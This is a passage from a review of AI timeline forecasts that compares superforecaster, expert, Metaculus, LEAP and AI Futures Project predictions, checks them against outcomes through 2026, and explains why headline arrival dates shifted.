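"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass as human in a two-hour test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and quickly learn a hard Atari game. The last column is based on only a few people's answers, five about Bostrom and nine about advanced AI.

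The superforecasters' long-range views were not very stable. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, using a definition based on replacing human labour. They also gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance of this before 2100. Those two estimates are inconsistent, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

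Some of the superforecasters' short-range forecasts failed within months. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares them with the assumptions in Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch AI's estimates had passed that figure by July 2023, and the first of the yearly questions in Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* later resolved at $178 million. The amount of computation a dollar could buy in 2023 was also outside their 90% interval for 2024. Some had used old prices, and so predicted that computation would cost more in future than it already did. For training costs, many had multiplied the current figure by a modest amount. But they lacked an important fact, because it was unclear in October 2022 how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4, as *XPT forecasts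 on some direct approach model inputs* points out.

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 may have been too high. It was more than ten times Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of the cost of the largest run to that point, and in 2022 Cotra had lowered the odds she gave to such a run.

These misses affect estimated arrival dates more directly than most, because Cotra's model uses the mispredicted quantities as inputs. With the superforecasters' figures, the model's probability of affordable transformative AI by 2050 falls from 46% to about 20%, and Hadshar puts the resulting median at about 2090. Most of the difference comes from the figures for later growth in spending and for the falling price of computation. The superforecasters' figures imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. A single training run had already cost more than half of that by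 the time Metaculus settled its question. Anyone who rejects the spending forecast should also reject the 2090 date.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

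| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every row, but the four outcomes were not independent, because the same few years of progress in language models produced them all. If they are treated as a single outcome, the evidence favours the experts' view of AI by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence because it counts the same progress four times.

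Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Both groups also expected too much of green technology, so their caution about AI did not extend to technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times the real amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

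### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Epoch AI more recently checked the forecasts of people who follow AI closely. It compared actual results with the median forecasts from a survey by the website AI Digest, which 421 people answered around the start of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The second column gives a range where OpenAI's announcement of its model o3 raised the starting point while the survey was open.

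| Question | Value when people answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
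| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was accurate for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. For FrontierMath, however, people who answered before o3 had a median about 30% below the final score, and those who answered afterwards overshot by about 10%. The RE-Bench result is based on one model's scores on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

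The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have taken it from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion to about $19 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue did, compared with 87% of those for RE-Bench.

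OpenAI rates the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The respondents also gave a 30% chance that it would raise this rating from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give much help to someone with only basic training.

### Two LEAP forecasts in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, which had 339 experts at the time. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked for forecasts of the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute reported median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 hours from the superforecasters. On 8 May, before the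 survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

The experts' forecast implies that task length doubles about every seven months, which is the older trend that Bengio and colleagues had used in February. At the four-month rate that Wiblin gave in August, it would exceed six hours by the end of the year. The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for eight-hour tasks, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. Someone who expected the trend to continue until December would have no obvious reason to expect it to slow so sharply afterwards. Perhaps the experts, like the ESPAI respondents, answered differently when asked for a date.

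In August and September 2025, LEAP had asked the harder question of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which people had solved one in 25 years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. A mathematician disputes the credit, but he had used AI in his own work on the problem, so the dispute hardly affects the answer to LEAP's question.

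Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this alone does not show that the experts were badly calibrated. The median expert's forecasts nearly matched the historical rate of one solution in 25 years, or 4% a year, which gives about a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. It was as if AI would not speed up mathematics at all before 2030. A quarter of the experts, however, gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. Experts who gave low probabilities often cited the historical rate or argued that the problems needed new concepts that current AI could not supply. Those who gave high probabilities cited AI's Olympiad medals and a claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem.

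Some forecasts were low because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. If LEAP counts only awarded prizes, the 2027 question could still resolve as "no", even though AI has done the mathematics. The waiting period did not affect the 2023 ESPAI forecast, because Grace and colleagues asked when AI would solve long-standing problems of this kind. The respondents' combined answer was 27 years, or 2050.

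### Which way the errors ran

Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. This was also true of the mathematics forecasts in Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting project of 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress most, while Metaculus users and Steinhardt were better calibrated.

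Some progress has been slower than forecast. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified rose less than the median respondent expected, and by 2023 AI had missed the forecast dates for folding laundry and for playing the computer game StarCraft. In Steinhardt's project, models also became resistant to deliberately misleading images more slowly than forecasters had predicted. Before the recent boom, forecasters may even have tended to expect progress too soon. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a check of 64 Metaculus questions from July 2021 that found weak, inconclusive signs of this. Assuming that AI will progress faster than forecast would have worked well for the past five years, but might not have worked in the five before.

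Forecasts about the use and effects of AI have not been clearly too high or too low overall. AI companies earned far more than expected in 2025, while public concern about AI rose much less than expected. Progress in medicine may be slower than forecast. LEAP's experts expected AI-discovered drugs to provide 1.6% of the sales of recently approved American drugs in 2027. Insilico Medicine began what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI only in September 2026, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years. The forecast could still come true if LEAP counts drugs found with older kinds of machine learning. On driverless cars, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* says AI's capabilities are growing faster than companies can use them,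 because companies must deal with regulation city by city.

Reviews that forecast feasibility, as ESPAI does, therefore have more reason to move their dates earlier than reviews that define transformative AI by its effect on the economy. Revenue is a poor guide to that effect, because thirty billion dollars a year is a lot for three companies but only about a thousandth of American output.

### From short-range scores to arrival dates

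Forecasters with good short-range records have so far disagreed about the long run, which makes those records less useful for judging long-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In the survey about 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 scored slightly higher on the benchmark questions than people who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

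A good explanation from Epoch AI is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a weak guide to it. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives them more weight, and no benchmark result can settle this disagreement by itself.

Benchmarks hardly measure some abilities, which limits how far a reader should use them to correct an old forecast. Suppose someone in 2022 gave a median of 2060, and benchmarks have since improved twice as fast as that person expected. Halving the whole 38-year wait gives 2041. But if half of the wait was for abilities such as learning a job over several months, only the other half should shrink, and the median moves to about 2050.

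According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, Muehlhauser's review of long-range forecasting in other fields found too little data to say whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer ranges. The tournament's next questions, including the one about Bostrom, resolve in 2030. They will test forecasts made about eight years ahead, a much shorter span than the 38 years between the tournament and the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI.

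## How the headline dates moved, and why

By late 2026, published dates for advanced AI ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century. In the spring, the median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, expected AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The same month, Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

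The table compares these dates with earlier headline estimates. Where a source gave no median, the table lists the nearest equivalent. For surveys, the wait runs from when respondents answered.

| Date | Source | Milestone | Median or nearest equivalent | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI Impacts, six surveys | Human-level AI | 2040–2050 | 25–35 |
| 2015–2016 | Muehlhauser | HLMI | 70% interval of about 2025–2135 | 10–120 |
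| 2016 | ESPAI | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky | TAI | At least 10% by 2036 | 20, to a 10% chance |
| September 2021 | Karnofsky | TAI | About 2060 | 39 |
| Summer 2022 | ESPAI | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
| January 2023 | Epoch AI, judgments | TAI, AGI or HLMI | 2045 | 22 |
| January 2023 | Epoch AI, models | Mostly TAI or AGI | 2089 | 66 |
| October 2023 | ESPAI | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| March 2025 | Todd, five groups | AGI | 25% chance by 2026 to 2047 | 1–22, to a 25% chance |
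| March 2026 | Ord | AI that doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | 12 |
| May 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI that most of the panel recognises | Between 2050 and 2065 | 24–39 |
| November 2026 | Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | About 2 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | About 1 |

The predicted waits for transformative AI have not shrunk steadily. They grew between 2015 and 2016, when AI Impacts began to ask a broader group of researchers about a more demanding milestone. In 2023, Epoch AI published a review that included waits of both 22 and 66 years.

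### Dates and waits

Muehlhauser saw the median date move later by about a year per year, which left the wait about the same. A consistent forecaster could do this too, although it can look like evasion. Suppose someone gives AI a 2% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The median wait is then 34 years. If ten years pass without AI and nothing else changes, the median wait is still 34 years, so the median date has moved ten years later.

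In ESPAI, by contrast, the forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the wait until then shrank. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of predictions, describes this as a decrease of about eight years. That is correct for the wait, using the figures AI Impacts first published, but a reader could easily think researchers had moved their date eight years earlier.

The same list has other examples from before the recent boom. Participants in a conference survey in January 2011 gave a median of 2050. A year or two later, Müller and Bostrom's four groups gave a median of 2040. In March 2016, 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence answered a question about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in many fields. Of these, 67.5% thought it was more than 25 years away and another 25% thought it would never arrive.

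Researchers' forecast dates moved much earlier only after 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts summarized the change as one to five decades.

Even then, some dates moved later. In 2023, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a combined forecast of 2050 for when AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, and their median was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI published its computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after that survey.

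People who follow AI closely have also reversed direction. During 2025, three forecasters who helped write the scenario *AI 2027* moved their dates for a "superhuman coder" later, towards the more cautious date of another forecasting group, FutureSearch (2026). Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in early 2026.

### Metaculus moved before the researchers

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so the site's median shows how their forecasts changed between surveys. The first and last figures below come from 80,000 Hours, and earlier reviewers recorded the others.

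| When | Median date for AGI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| September 2021 | 2055 | 34 |
| End of May 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| October 2022 | 2039 | 17 |
| December 2024 | 2031 | 6–7 |

The median date had moved about 30 years earlier by June 2022, and it moved only nine years more over the next two and a half years. Most of the change therefore came before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers who answered ESPAI in summer 2022 still gave 2060.

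Metaculus users may have been paying closer attention than the researchers. The site may also have attracted new users who already expected AGI soon. The question had 314 forecasters in October 2022 and more than 1,000 responses by December 2024. The median would fall in either case, so readers can't tell from it how many people changed their minds.

80,000 Hours also doubts that the question tests the right abilities. The question requires skill with robots, though an AI could do remote work or speed up science without it. But an AI doesn't have to work independently for long periods or have new scientific ideas to pass, so one that passes could still be unable to do most remote jobs.

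### Four reasons a date can move

A headline date can move because forecasters have new evidence or because a reviewer has changed the milestone, the sources or their weighting. Readers learn about AI only from changes caused by new evidence.

The clearest example of new evidence moving a headline date is ESPAI, where the date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Neither the questions nor the added venues explain the change, so the most likely cause is what happened in AI during those 14 months.

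New evidence of fast progress doesn't always lead a forecaster to predict an earlier date. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported that AI's progress on software tasks had been about 50% faster in 2025 than its historical rate. On its own, that would be a reason to expect AGI sooner, but Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for a much larger jump, which hadn't happened.

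Some headline dates moved partly because the milestone changed. An easier milestone makes the date earlier, which explains part of Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040. A harder one can hide how much earlier a forecast has become. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 for AI that could replace a company's programmers. In November, the project's headline date was 2027, about a year earlier, for AI that could replace the researchers as well. Because the new milestone was harder, the project's views had shifted by more than the difference between the two dates.

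The type of estimate can change too. *AI 2027* was based on its authors' modal forecast, the single most likely date, which Todd points out was earlier than their median. Anyone who mistook the year in the title for their median would wrongly conclude that they had hardly changed their minds by November 2026.

In 2021, Karnofsky estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2060. Sixteen months later, Epoch AI's average of judgment-based forecasts had a median of 2045 because it included additional sources. Epoch AI left Karnofsky's forecast unchanged, and the ESPAI survey it used gave almost the same date as the survey Karnofsky had used. Applying Epoch AI's formula and weights to those two sources alone gives a 42% chance by 2050 and a median of about 2060. Adding Cotra's personal forecast raises the chance by 2050 to just over 50% and brings the median to about 2050. Adding Metaculus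 and Samotsvety as well raises the chance to 57% and brings the median to 2045.

The whole 15-year difference therefore comes from the three added sources. But some of it reflects new evidence, because Cotra and the Metaculus users had revised their forecasts since 2021. By including these revised forecasts, Epoch AI captured a change of opinion that did not yet appear in the survey.

Changing how survey answers are weighted can change which way the headline date moves. The 2023 median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, but when Adamczewski pooled the HLMI answers with those about full automation of labor, the median was 2073. If AI Impacts had started pooling the answers in 2023 and compared the result with the 2060 it had published for the previous wave, the headline date would have moved 13 years later instead of 13 years earlier.

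In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began to combine three ways of estimating when AI could replace programmers. It extrapolated the length of tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three, so the project's overall forecasts moved only slightly.

### What LEAP's median of 2050 means

LEAP asks a fixed group of people new questions every month. When it began in 2025, its expert group consisted of 339 people: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions.

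In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

The institute then asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happened, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

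The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. If *F*(*t*) is the probability of AGI by year *t* on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, the overall probability is

*P*(*t*) = 0.8 × *F*(*t*)

*P*(*t*) reaches 50% when *F*(*t*) reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The overall median is therefore the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast, halfway between the 50th percentile (2050) and the 75th (2065). If the probability rises evenly between those years, the date is 2057 or 2058. The same calculation gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

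These figures are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately, and the expert who gave the median answer on whether AGI will arrive may not have given the median answer on when. The panel might also take time to agree that a system qualifies as AGI, in which case AGI would arrive before the forecast date.

The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. The tournament used a different definition and different experts, so the comparison doesn't prove that superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have.

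Another LEAP question gives better evidence of how views changed, because the institute put it to the same people twice, about nine months apart. Participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, average ratings rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than one point.

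### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's November revision was much larger. The project's main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo expected this sooner than the other authors did, and gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially.

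Lifland and colleagues name a report by METR as the biggest reason their dates moved. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

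They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in general capability on software research | July or December 2027 |
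| Use the project's own model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The close agreement is weaker support than it appears, because several of the methods rely on recent figures from one company. Its staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, as the authors acknowledge. But most of the simple extrapolations assume that AI won't speed up research any further, so their dates would be too late if it does.

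The forecast is also sensitive to the uncertainty in METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4. The authors estimate a factor of 1.2 for May 2026, so the bottom of METR's range would mean almost no change since then, and little reason for a dramatic revision.

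Mowshowitz (2026) responded to the same METR report in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He agreed with the direction of the change but gave a superhuman AI researcher somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He thought the report should have been less of a surprise, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast their own research was moving, and that many people were only now making revisions they should have made months earlier. If he is right, part of the November shift is a delayed response to older evidence.

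The idea that AI could speed up its own development also reached a wider audience. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) wrote on the military news site Defense One that this speedup could create "a runaway loop" and that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

### Why the forecasts are decades apart

Mowshowitz points out that people discussing timelines may mean the arrival of a particular ability, its effects on the physical world, or the moment when people can no longer change course. The AI Futures Project's headline date concerns AI research alone, while LEAP's definition of AGI requires an AI to excel in every office job. An AI could be a superb researcher years before it was a competent lawyer or accountant.

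But different milestones explain only a small part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. It requires at least as much capability as LEAP's AGI. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. LEAP's requirements for cost, commercial availability and agreement among the panel might add a few years, but hardly decades.

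The six months between the two forecasts don't explain the gap either. In August, three months after the LEAP survey closed, Kokotajlo already gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. He and his co-authors expect such an AI to help build more general systems quickly.

The forecasters differ more. Lifland and colleagues are a small group whose main work is forecasting AI, and people who expect AI soon are more likely to choose that job. LEAP's experts come from several professions, but profession seems to matter little. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts in the panel's first three waves. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the roughly 20 expected by chance.

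The forecasters also disagree about how much to infer from METR's time-horizon trend. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt estimated that this horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. On 20 November 2026, METR reported that the doubling time had fallen to about 110 days, and that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks.

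Forecasters often can't tell whether a faster trend will last. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, says many of his forecasts were too low because he had placed them halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued.

Disagreement about how fast AI's task length is doubling would, by itself, separate the forecasts by only a couple of years. The length would have to double 6.2 times to go from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours. AI would reach that length in the autumn of 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in the middle of 2030 at the older rate of every seven months.

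The LEAP experts must disagree with the AI Futures Project about something besides speed. Their median dates were 2030 for AI completing eight-hour software tasks and, if it arrives this century, 2050 for AGI. If task length kept doubling every seven months between those dates, AI in 2050 would be completing tasks that take a person more than ten million years. The experts must expect the trend to slow or stop, or believe that AGI requires abilities that longer software tasks don't measure.

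There is a good case for the second belief. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project itself had stopped relying mainly on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what task length would allow an AI to replace a company's programmers. It now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies, which is closer to the milestone but harder to observe from outside those companies.

The next two years will test the early forecasts much more than the late ones. If nobody slows development, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. That outcome would hardly affect the LEAP experts' median, because most of them didn't expect AGI nearly that soon.
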